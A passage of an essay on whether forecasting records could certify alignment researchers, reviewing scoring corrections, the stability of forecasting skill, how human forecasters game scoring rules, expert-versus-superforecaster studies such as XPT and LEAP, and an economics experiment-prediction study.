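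Results from ForecastBench, a public benchmark used mainly to compare AI forecasters, show how hard it is to beat a good baseline. On some questions, forecasters see the current prediction-market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters as of August 2026. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the price they were given and would have done better by copying it. No forecaster had beaten the price after correction for running 527 tests at once.

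Scoring forecasters against yes-or-no outcomes lets luck affect their scores. If an event with a true probability of 5% happens, a forecaster who sensibly said 6% gets a very bad score. In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) reduce this luck by scoring each forecaster against the average forecast of the most accurate other contestants, using outcomes to decide who those contestants are. If that average is 4%, the forecaster who said 6% gets a very good score. The researchers tested the method on a 2023 contest with 50 questions and 1,683 forecasters, and on a later IARPA tournament. In both, these scores predicted accuracy on held-out questions better than ordinary Brier scores did.

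The method suits a large contest better than a small field like alignment because it needs many people to answer the same questions. It can also lower the score of someone who is right when all the best forecasters are wrong, and outsiders looking for alignment experts would particularly want to find that person.

Better tools for writing questions help more straightforwardly. Bosse and colleagues built a system of AI agents that wrote 1,499 forecasting questions from news articles and company reports, and other agents settled them a few months later. They estimate, from a sample of 100 that a person checked carefully, that about 4% of the questions were too flawed to settle, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. The agents settled about 5% wrongly. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues can detect differences of 0.004 in Brier score with the 1,417 questions in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting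 Agents*. Large question sets are much more useful for ranking AI forecasters than human ones, because a person can't answer that many questions in a day and an AI system can.

### Allowing for difficult questions

Ana and Ben answered the same questions, but real researchers would tend to choose questions from their own specialities. Someone who forecasts well-studied kinds of training, where the answer is nearly always no, will have a better Brier score than an equally skilled researcher who forecasts new kinds.

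The simplest correction compares each forecaster only with others on the same question. The organiser subtracts the average score on the question from the person's score, then divides by the standard deviation of all the scores on it. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) calls the average of these adjusted scores across questions a standardised Brier score. With this adjustment, a poor score on a question that everyone forecast badly has little effect on a person's average.

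A more elaborate correction borrows from school examinations. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of the people and the properties of the questions at the same time. In its most common form, a person with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates people just above that difficulty from people just below it. A very easy sum can't separate two good mathematicians, but it can separate two weak ones. *An IRT forecasting model* adapts this approach to probabilities and proper scoring rules, so that good forecasts on revealing questions count for more.

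A person who forecasts late may look better than one who forecasts early merely because more is known by then. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) found that forecasts in a geopolitical tournament grew steadily more accurate as the resolution date approached. Their models, which account for both timing and question difficulty, identified skilled forecasters better than simpler scores did.

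All these corrections need enough people to answer each question, because the organiser has to estimate its difficulty from their answers. In a field of a few hundred researchers with different specialities, these estimates would be rough. A mechanical baseline, such as always forecasting how often similar training has made models worse, can partly replace the crowd, but it doesn't account for questions that look ordinary and happen to be hard.

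A single figure for ability also assumes that all questions measure the same skill. Someone who is good at predicting sycophancy may be poor at predicting sabotage. An organiser could only find this out by scoring the topics separately, which would split an already short record.

### Whether skill lasts

A credential describes past forecasts, but people use it to decide whom to trust next year. If rankings changed completely from year to year, the credential would be useless for that decision, even if it measured last year's results exactly.

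Atanasov and colleagues checked this with the ordinary participants in the Good Judgment Project by correlating their ranks in one season with their ranks in the next. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same rank, and 0 would mean that rank in one season didn't help predict rank in the next. Among participants who stated probabilities directly, the correlation was 0.37 between the second and third seasons and 0.44 between the third and fourth. Among those who traded in play-money prediction markets, it was 0.25 and then 0.18. Earnings in a market can depend on a few large bets, which may be why they are less reliable.

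A correlation of about 0.4 means rank in one season explains about 16% of the variation in rank in the next. The rest is partly luck and partly real change. If it were all luck, records twice as long would have a correlation of about 0.57, and records five times as long about 0.77. Forecasting skill is therefore probably more stable than it appears from the raw figures. Those figures also leave out the superforecasters, whose skill seemed to persist. In the third season, those who had already held the title for a year had better Brier scores than those who had just earned it.

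Forecasting skill in geopolitics lasts enough to make a long record useful, but not enough to make a single season's ranking reliable. Nobody appears to have measured whether it lasts in alignment. Political questions in 2014 resembled those in 2013, but a researcher who learned how one generation of models responded to training may find that the next responds differently.

### Short tests in place of long records

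Because long records take time to build, some researchers have tried to use tests that take an hour or two to predict who will forecast well. Himmelstein and colleagues found that measures of intelligence and reasoning help most when little is known about a forecaster's past performance. As results come in, past accuracy becomes the stronger predictor.

Atanasov and Himmelstein sort the possible signs of forecasting skill into five kinds, roughly in order, starting with those that track accuracy most closely. The five are past accuracy, agreement with the consensus of other forecasters, behaviour such as how often a person updates a forecast, psychological tests, and expertise, which includes degrees, publications and knowledge of the subject.

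The Forecasting Research Institute has developed the best-known short tests. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes tests that adapt to each person's earlier answers and predict forecasting skill without waiting for events to happen. A related project, *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, takes one hour and combines reasoning tasks, such as using base rates properly and updating a probability on new evidence, with some forecasting questions about real events. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency* (Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues) describes forecasting questions in which people give five increasing values for an unknown future number, rather than one probability, to show how uncertain they are.

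According to its developers, the test explains 75% of the variation in how accurately people forecast a wide range of events. The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as well as superforecasters who had earned the title in tournaments. Two-thirds of the superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so a cut-off there would have excluded a third of them. A post on the newsletter *Telling the Future*, also titled *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, describes an earlier version that explained over 60% of the variation. The reasoning tasks alone explained about 40%, and the test was better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best. Even the short tests get much of their predictive power from real forecasts, which can't be scored until the questions resolve.

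A general test of this kind has no questions about alignment, so it couldn't certify alignment expertise, but it could help organisers interpret an alignment record. If scores on a one-hour test about ordinary events predicted almost perfectly who would do well on Chen and colleagues' questions, then a good record on those questions would mostly show general forecasting skill. If some researchers did much better on the alignment questions than their general scores predicted, the difference would be better evidence that they understood something about models. Giving candidates both tests would take little extra time.

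### Choosing questions, copying and keeping quiet

This section has so far assumed that candidates are honest, but people who want a credential have reasons not to be, and several forecasting platforms have given forecasters opportunities to game their scores. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) examined three of them: Metaculus, Good Judgment Open (a public site from the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project) and CSET-Foretell (which asked about technology and security).

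The easiest way to game the score is to choose easy questions. The expected Brier score of a perfect forecaster on an event with probability q is q(1 − q), which is highest, and so worst, at 50%. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster with an average score of 0.16 (0.2 × 0.8) should, to protect that average, skip every question whose probability lies between 20% and 80%, even when they know the probability exactly. A forecast between 40% and 60% would make the average worse whatever happens. Outsiders would most like help with uncertain questions about models, which are the ones a forecaster protecting a good score would avoid.

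A platform can instead add up points over all questions, but then people gain by answering as many as possible. Lawsen and Sempere, one of whom ranked in Metaculus's top 50, judged that a newcomer who copied the crowd's median forecast could reach the site's top 100 within a few months. At least one person in the top ten had done worse per question than the crowd. If an alignment scheme displayed other people's forecasts and rewarded volume, a candidate could earn a respectable record by copying the average. Organisers can prevent this by hiding forecasts until everyone has answered, and can prevent selective answering by requiring every candidate to answer every question. Where that requirement isn't practical, Lawsen and Sempere suggest giving a candidate the crowd's median on any question left blank.

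A scoring rule can also be improper by accident. Good Judgment Open averaged each person's Brier score over the time a question stayed open. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an event happens within two weeks, and that otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves as no. If the event happens, the question closes early and the forecasts from those two weeks make up the whole score. If it doesn't, they make up only two fifty-seconds of it. A person who says p during the first two weeks and 0% afterwards therefore has an expected score of

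0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

This is lowest when p is about 74%, even though the forecaster believes 10%. With a short enough early period, a forecaster who believes 1% does best by saying nearly 100%. Sempere and Lawsen found that forecasts on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office started much too high, which is what this flaw would produce. They don't think anyone exploited it deliberately, since people can learn from their scores without working out the formula.

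The organisation behind the site told Sempere and Lawsen that it knew of the problem and had raised it during the IARPA tournament, but the other participants had voted against correcting it. The platform for its own superforecasters used a proper scoring rule. The remedy is to weight a question that closes early by the share of its planned time that has passed. Alignment questions are often vulnerable because they can close early only with a yes, as with "Will any laboratory report before December that a model sabotaged a test?" Without the correction, a platform would reward researchers for overstating the risk at the start of each such question.

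Candidates also gain by keeping what they know to themselves, since a useful comment helps their rivals. In a Metaculus tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes, so few people took part at first that the organisers began to require at least three comments from each participant. One top-ten forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that they commented less over time, "especially on tournaments with monetary rewards", because it was better not to share. Some people have also spread false information. In 2017 Delphi Analytica published a poll that showed the musician Kid Rock ahead in a Michigan Senate race. The price of a bet on his opponent fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 cents.

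Secrecy would do more harm in alignment than in a hobby tournament, because researchers' reasons for expecting a failure may help others prevent it. Sempere and Lawsen suggest scoring groups, so that members gain by telling one another what they know. But a group's score is weak evidence about any one member, and a credential should describe an individual. Organisers could instead collect written reasons with each forecast and publish them after the question closes.

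### Exaggerating and hedging to come first

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if people want the best average score, but most contests reward whoever comes first. Suppose one forecaster thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening and another thinks it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Witkowski and colleagues use this kind of example to show that contestants often gain by exaggerating.

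Contestants do this. In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won a contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, to predict college basketball results. He explained afterwards that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

Exaggerating forecasts helps most in contests with few questions. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a perfect forecaster among 30 players, with five questions and prizes for the top three. The forecaster won a prize 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly, hardly better than chance, and 17.3% of the time when distorting two of the five forecasts. With ten or more questions, the gain from distorting any one forecast was much smaller.

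Having many questions in a forecasting contest does not guarantee that contestants will be nearly honest. Forecasting researchers had long assumed that it did, but Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) disproved this in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*. In their example, one expert knows that each event has a 90% chance of going a certain way, and her rivals know nothing and say 50%, so they score 0.25 on every question. If the expert honestly says 90%, she scores 0.01 on each question that goes her way and 0.81 on each that doesn't, so she stays ahead as long as fewer than 30% go against her. If she hedges by saying 70%, she stays ahead as long as fewer than 40% do.

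When there are many questions, hedging raises her chance of winning only slightly, because she would almost certainly have won anyway. But anyone who relied on her published forecasts would be twenty points off on every question. Monroe and colleagues also found that two contestants will be roughly honest when neither is sure how good the other is and both have a real chance of winning, conditions that may be common in practice.

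Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest can make honesty strictly the best policy if it always picks the same winner from the same forecasts and outcomes. They therefore use a lottery. For a single question, each of the n contestants wins the prize with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

where a score is 1 − (p − o)², so that higher is better. Applied to the two forecasters above, with the rival saying 90%, the one who believes 80% has a 50.5% chance of winning if she is honest, and a 49.4% chance if she says 95%. Exaggerating no longer pays, because only her own average score matters.

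When there are many questions, the organisers can run a lottery for one point on each, and the person with the most points wins. Contestants still do best by forecasting honestly, as long as they believe the questions are independent. With enough questions the best forecaster almost always wins, but the number needed can be very large. Among 100 contestants, a perfect forecaster whose rivals are all hopeless has only a 2% chance of winning each point. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) showed that the number of questions needed grows slightly faster than the number of contestants. In an ordinary contest with honest contestants, it would grow only with the logarithm of their number.

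Frongillo and colleagues also designed an alternative that needs about as few questions as the ordinary contest. It uses a smoothed rule, under which a small change in one forecast only slightly changes anyone's chance of winning, so contestants do best by giving forecasts close to their true beliefs. Srinivasan and colleagues knew of no serious competition that had used either method, and think the randomness is an important reason. A lottery can be a fair enough way to award prize money, but outsiders would learn less about someone from a certificate that depends partly on a lottery.

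These lotteries also work only if the prize is what people mainly want. Sempere and Lawsen point out that if a high rank is worth more to a forecaster's reputation than the money, forecasters will again be tempted to exaggerate, and they suggest keeping the winners anonymous. A credential can't do that, because it is meant to be public. A fixed pass mark, such as a Brier score below 0.15, would remove the rivalry between candidates, but anyone just short of it with a few questions left would still gain by gambling.

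A more promising approach for alignment is to publish each person's average score on a compulsory set of questions, with its margin of error, and announce no winner. Readers could still rank the scores themselves, but they would see when the margins overlapped, and a tiny lead would bring less fame.

### Forecasting one's own experiments

Unlike most election forecasters, alignment researchers can affect the outcomes they predict, because they run many of the experiments that would settle the questions. A researcher who has forecast that a kind of training will make a model deceptive can choose the training data, the length of training and the prompts that measure deception. If the result is disappointing, she can decide that the run had a bug and repeat it. She may not be cheating, because every researcher makes dozens of such decisions and it is easy to look harder for mistakes when a result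 is unexpected.

Forecasters with inside knowledge are also hard to compare with others. Someone who has seen a small pilot run may say 95% and be right because she had better information, even if she doesn't understand the subject better. An AI system may have a similar advantage if it saw the answers during training.

A scheme could have the experiments run by a team that doesn't forecast. That team would have to fix the data, the test and the threshold for a yes before anyone answers. Chen and colleagues' format would make this fairly easy, since it already settles each question by a fixed rule. Candidates would submit their probabilities before training began, which would also prevent anyone from claiming afterwards to have foreseen a result. Researchers could still forecast their own experiments for practice, but those forecasts wouldn't count toward their scores.

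## Domain experts and generalists in forecasting tournaments

A scheme in which a hundred honest candidates each forecast several hundred well-written questions about model behaviour would reliably find people who are good at such questions. But a high score would only point to alignment expertise if outsiders couldn't do equally well. People who follow forecasting often say that domain experts forecast no better than practised generalists, and some say they forecast worse. Fewer studies support these claims than their popularity suggests, and some of the best-known studies didn't compare the two groups at all.

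### Tetlock's political experts

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going and what would happen next. Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that this raised the question of what "expert" even meant. The disagreement between Hinton and LeCun about the dangers of AI may raise the same question.

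For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected experts' political forecasts and compared them with what happened. Specialists in a region predicted its future little better than random guessing, and no better than "dilettantes" forecasting outside their own subject. Leech and Yagudin note in *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (Institute for Progress, 2023) that statistical models did better than Tetlock's human forecasters. Among the humans, "hedgehogs" relied on a single theory, a group that would include an alignment researcher with one grand theory of how AI goes wrong. They consistently did worse than "foxes", who drew on many theories and sources.

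These results are a reason to be wary of trusting specialists because of their titles, but they don't show that good amateurs beat specialists. Nobody had yet identified amateurs with a proven forecasting record, so Leech and Yagudin don't count the book as evidence on how such people compare with experts.

### The story that amateurs beat spies by 30%

The Good Judgment Project looked for skilled amateur forecasters among its volunteers in IARPA's tournament and called the best of them superforecasters. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives error scores of 0.146 for the combined forecasts of superforecasters and 0.195 for those of regular forecasters, which is about 25% lower for the superforecasters. Some volunteers clearly forecast much better than others, but these figures don't include any experts.

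People quote the claim that superforecasters beat American intelligence analysts, who could see classified information, by 30%. The figure began as a leak to David Ignatius, a *Washington Post* columnist, and the intelligence agencies never denied it. In 2017 members of the Good Judgment Project repeated it in print, citing a study by Goldstein and three colleagues, but Leech and Yagudin found that the study doesn't support the claim.

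The study covered 139 geopolitical questions. The analysts had traded in a classified prediction market, and the researchers compared its prices, as the analysts' joint forecast, with the project's best method for combining volunteers' forecasts. This method averaged each volunteer's latest probability, giving more weight to people with a good record, relevant expertise or a promising psychological profile, and then pushed the average towards 0% or 100%. The researchers chose this method from about twenty after the results were in, although several others came within 2% of it.

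The volunteers' combined forecasts were about 35% better than the analysts', but the method used to combine them was much more sophisticated. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. When volunteers also traded in a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts. Leech and Yagudin put the volunteers' advantage in a fair comparison at 10%, which was not statistically significant.

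The study didn't test superforecasters as a group either. A commenter on Leech and Yagudin's review pointed out that the pool contained thousands of ordinary volunteers and only a few dozen superforecasters. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, confirmed that there was no separate superforecaster pool. Leech and Yagudin corrected their review, and as of March 2022 they knew of no research comparing superforecasters with the analysts' market.

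It is also unclear whether the analysts were experts on these questions. Another commenter noted that analysts specialise while the tournament covered a wide range of topics, so someone who studied the Horn of Africa may have forecast the price of the rouble. The analysts chose which questions to answer, and some may have treated the market as a break from work.

Experts have done better than generalists in some cases and worse in others. In early December 2021, American intelligence agencies called the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine "notable", and later "very high". Metaculus users didn't put the chance of an invasion above 50% until mid-February, and days before the battle of Kyiv they gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter the city. But one of the earliest warnings about COVID-19 came from an anonymous Metaculus user, while many public health experts were playing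 down the risk. Metaculus users also beat a panel of experts at predicting American COVID-19 cases and deaths.

### Experts and forecasters on the same questions

After reviewing all the studies they could find, Leech and Yagudin were 99% confident that good forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that they beat simple models. They were much less sure that good forecasters beat experts, because few studies had compared the two and most of those had flaws. Some used too few experts to produce a good average, and in others the experts had goals besides accuracy. In the best study, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally.

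Only one study compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. Hypermind, a company that runs prediction markets, tracked both groups on 217 questions about infectious diseases, and the experienced forecasters did about 3% better than the average expert. People who were both experts and experienced forecasters did best. The experts had all volunteered, so they were probably better at forecasting than most of their colleagues, and the forecasters' lead over ordinary experts may be larger than 3%.

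The most important result for a credential is that people with both subject knowledge and forecasting experience did better than other experienced forecasters, which suggests that subject knowledge helps with forecasting. Leech and Yagudin suspect, with 33% confidence, that an expert needs only basic training and a willingness to forecast regularly to match the best forecasters. If so, scoring alignment researchers might improve their forecasting as well as show who was already good at it.

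The Forecasting Collaborative, a group of social scientists that the psychologist Igor Grossmann helped to lead, tested subject knowledge more directly. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023) reports the group's two tournaments on 12 monthly measures of American society, including life satisfaction, support for each political party, polarisation, and racial and gender bias. In May 2020, 86 teams received 39 months of past data and predicted each of the next 12 months. In November, 120 teams received six more months of data and predicted the remaining six months.

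The organisers compared the scientists' forecasts with three mechanical ones: the historical average, a random walk (in which each month's value is the last one plus a random change) and a straight line through past data. In the first tournament they also gave the same data to 802 members of the public. Overall, the scientists did no better than the public, though they were more accurate on four of the 12 measures, including life satisfaction and polarisation, and about equal on the other eight. The scientists beat all three mechanical forecasts on one measure in the first tournament and on five in the second. Even when the organisers kept only the five best forecasts for each measure, the straight line had a smaller error about half the time.

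The scientists' methods were part of the problem. About half the teams ignored the data they had received and relied on theory or intuition. In the first tournament, those teams did no better than the public, but the teams that modelled the data did better. Simple models also forecast better than complicated ones. A scientist who knows a lot about prejudice can therefore still forecast it badly by relying on theory instead of the trend in the data.

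Teams with a member who had published on the topic were more accurate, the finding that defenders of expertise usually cite, but this accounted for only about 0.7% of the variation in accuracy. Experience of earlier forecasting tournaments accounted for about 1%, although that result only just reached statistical significance. Either fact would be almost no help in choosing between two particular scientists. The scientists' confidence had no relation to their accuracy.

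The first year of the pandemic was also unusually hard to forecast, and the scientists did worst in its first six months, when several measures changed sharply. Specialists may do better in calmer years, but so would linear extrapolation. Alignment is more like the pandemic year, since each new generation of models can break the previous trend.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The fullest comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts online with people of their own type. The organisers next merged each group of superforecasters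 with a group of experts, and the merged groups debated the questions and forecast again. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and also rewarded persuasive arguments.

The tournament had 172 questions, some about the next two years and others about the year 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how participants did on the 38 questions that had known answers by mid-2025.

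Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field had nearly identical scores. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was not statistically significant. It was 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the rankings to about the 57th percentile. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

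However, individual participants failed to beat two simple baselines, one that always forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. If a rare disaster doesn't happen by 2024, a careful expert who gave it a 3% chance scores slightly worse than a rule that always forecasts 0%, though that rule would be a terrible guide to rare catastrophes. Still, the result casts doubt on Leech and Yagudin's 95% confidence that good forecasters beat simple models.

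Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing the right kind of person. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which is more than five times the biggest gap between groups. There was weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, and none that it beat extrapolating the trend. A funder who wants accurate forecasts about AI would probably gain more by asking twenty reasonable people than by finding the best one. A credential identifies good individuals, so it can't provide this gain by itself.

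### What the AI questions showed

The two groups differed more on AI. Four of the resolved questions were about AI's results on three benchmarks and in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
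| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts were less wrong on every question. The ratios measure the strength of this evidence, as in Goldman's calculation for a novice who hears an expert's opinion. If the four outcomes were independent, a novice with no initial preference between the two sets of forecasts should multiply the ratios and favour the experts' by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. If the outcomes moved entirely together, they count as a single result, and the odds are nearer 3 to 1. The true odds are somewhere in between, so the AI questions favour the experts, but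 not decisively.

Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost about $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster technical progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own field. If so, the experts' lead on AI may come partly from that tendency as well as from their knowledge.

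An alignment scheme could have the same problem. Suppose one researcher always expects training to make models worse and another always expects it to be harmless. In a year when many models turn out badly, the pessimist will look more knowledgeable, even if neither can tell one kind of training from another. Organisers could detect this by including plenty of questions whose answer turns out to be no, and by reporting discrimination separately from the overall score.

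The tournament's organisers had also hoped to learn whether accurate short-term forecasters had distinctive views on long-term risks to humanity. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and beliefs about risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The scores so far therefore give an outsider no reason to prefer either the worried or the unworried forecasters, though they leave open who is right about 2100.

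A weak correlation is less surprising if people who disagree about the long term often agree about the short term. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, participants agreed significantly more about nearer-term AI outcomes than about AI risks. When a participant who is worried about AI risk and one who isn't give nearly the same forecast for next year's benchmark result, an outsider can't use that result to decide which of them to trust.

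The next group of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought it unlikely. One such event can strongly support the more alarmed group, but the less alarmed group would need many such events not to happen to gain similar support.

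### Newer forecasts about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks only about AI. *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year series of surveys. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. The institute doesn't appear to have published accuracy scores for the three groups yet, but some of their forecasts can already be checked against what happened.

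In spring 2026 the panel forecast a measure from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's work, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model had reached 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median forecasts for the end of the year as 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, which already exceeded the public's forecast and was within half an hour of the other two. Experts and superforecasters differed by only six minutes, so this question will provide almost no evidence about whether expertise helps.

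In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, compares a wider set of forecasts with what had happened by October. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and that AI experts came closer but still underestimated progress. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

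The comparison uses one panellist's selection of questions and is not a formal scoring, but the result matches the institute's earlier tournament, in which experts also led on AI. It also gives another reason to suspect that the lead comes partly from expecting fast progress. Todd found that the heads of AI companies, who have a financial motive to exaggerate, were only a little too optimistic. When progress is rapid, anyone strongly inclined to expect rapid progress will have a good record.

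Recognised AI researchers also made some very bad forecasts. Todd cites a December 2024 survey that asked more than 1,000 researchers with papers at leading conferences when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics. Their median answer was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that its experts expected this sooner, with the median expert giving a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these problems, each with a million-dollar prize. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had given that a 7% chance by the end of 2027. If the result holds, the median answer in the 2024 survey was wrong by nearly thirty years, even though publication at a leading conference is about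 as good a credential as AI research has.

Experts also disagree considerably with each other. In the panel's first results, about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. The average expert forecast is therefore a poor guide to what a particular expert thinks, and comparing group averages hides most of the differences that a credential is supposed to reveal.

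People who both study a subject and practise forecasting seem to do well on AI, as they did on infectious diseases. The three AI Futures Project staff who agreed to appear by name in the 2025 survey all finished in the top tenth. They gained most on a cybersecurity benchmark, where progress was faster than the average participant expected, and on AI's prominence as a public issue, which grew more slowly than expected. Their lead therefore can't come only from always expecting fast progress, although they did overestimate progress on two other benchmarks.

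These rankings are limited evidence because staff who did badly may have preferred not to appear, and the other participants were not a random sample of generalists. According to Epoch AI, AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and posts on X. The rankings also depended on when people forecast. The staff member in 41st place had forecast before OpenAI released its o3 model, and ranked 8th among the 138 people who did so.

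### Why experts and generalists might score the same

Experts may know more than generalists but be worse at turning what they know into probabilities. Most have never had a forecast scored. The researcher from earlier who could sort questions into 4% and 40% cases had a Brier score of 0.139 when she stated those figures. If she is overconfident and says 0% and 65% instead, her score worsens to 0.171. That is almost the same as the 0.172 of someone who says 22% every time, even though only she can tell which models are at risk.

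Training would help her, since her mistake has nothing to do with alignment. An organiser could also correct her forecasts after the first hundred questions, having seen that events she gives a 65% chance happen 40% of the time. This explanation fits the disease study, where experts with forecasting experience came first, and the results for social scientists, who did best when they combined theory with data. If it is right, a first year of scores would badly underrate many good alignment researchers.

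The questions may also not require expert knowledge. When always predicting "no change" beats every forecaster, knowing the subject can't help much, and may even lead experts to predict change. Leech and Yagudin note that research mathematics does require expertise, since people without the training often can't understand the question. Questions about model behaviour probably lie between these extremes. A superforecaster can easily understand "Will this model become more deceptive after training on insecure code?" and look up how often similar training has had that effect. A question about which internal feature of the network will change is harder to answer from a base rate, but also harder to write and settle.

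The tournament may also have had too few questions to show a gap between experts and generalists. Its 38 resolved questions covered several unrelated subjects, and it takes hundreds to tell apart two people whose forecasts differ by ten points. Having 169 participants evens out individual mistakes, but they all faced the same 38 outcomes, and if those happened to favour cautious people, they favoured all of them. There may still be a difference, in either direction, even if the result isn't statistically significant.

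The comparison is also uneven, because superforecasters are the most accurate 2% of a large group of volunteers, while the experts mostly earned their places through jobs and publications. Equal scores therefore mean that the best generalists matched fairly typical experts. Leech and Yagudin point out that the research provides little evidence on how the best forecasters compare with the best experts. They also observe that policymakers often have to choose between an excellent forecaster and an average expert, because forecasters have public scores and experts don't. This is a reason to score experts, since scoring could identify the best of them, who may forecast better than anyone in these studies.

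Experts can be useful for their explanations as well as their probabilities. The superforecaster Michael Story recalls Dominic Cummings, who advised the British prime minister during the pandemic, saying that some of the most useful material he received explained what was going on, which helped people think about their options. If an AI company's model starts to deceive its users, the company needs to know what to change in the training, and a generalist who correctly gave the deception a 40% chance may not be able to say.

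A scheme for scoring alignment researchers could test which of these explanations applies. It would put the same questions to alignment researchers, alignment researchers with a few months of forecasting practice, and superforecasters, and compare all three groups with a baseline that always states the base rate. If the practised researchers beat both other groups, researchers know something useful and had lacked only practice. If nobody beat the baseline by much, the questions would be a poor test of expertise, and the organisers would need different ones. If the groups' margins of error overlapped, the organisers would need results from more models before they could conclude anything.

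## Predicting experiments and the behaviour of models

Tournament questions cover elections, epidemics and AI exam scores. A scheme for alignment researchers would be narrower, scoring them only on how well they predict the results of particular experiments. The closest thing to a trial of such a scheme comes from economics.

### Forecasting a keyboard experiment

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) asked 208 academics to forecast the results of an experiment on what makes people work hard. Nearly 10,000 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, pressed the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes and scored a point for each pair. DellaVigna and Pope split the workers at random into 18 groups of about 550 and varied one paragraph of the instructions between groups. Some groups earned a bonus for every 100 points, some earned money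 for a charity, and some only read how other people had done.

The forecasters saw the average scores of three groups, one paid no bonus, one paid 1 cent per 100 points and one paid 10 cents per 100 points. They then predicted the averages of the other 15 groups. Five people drawn at random received $1,000 minus a penalty for their squared errors, which rewarded honest guesses. DellaVigna and Pope didn't look at the 15 results until the academics had answered. An alignment scheme would need much the same precautions.

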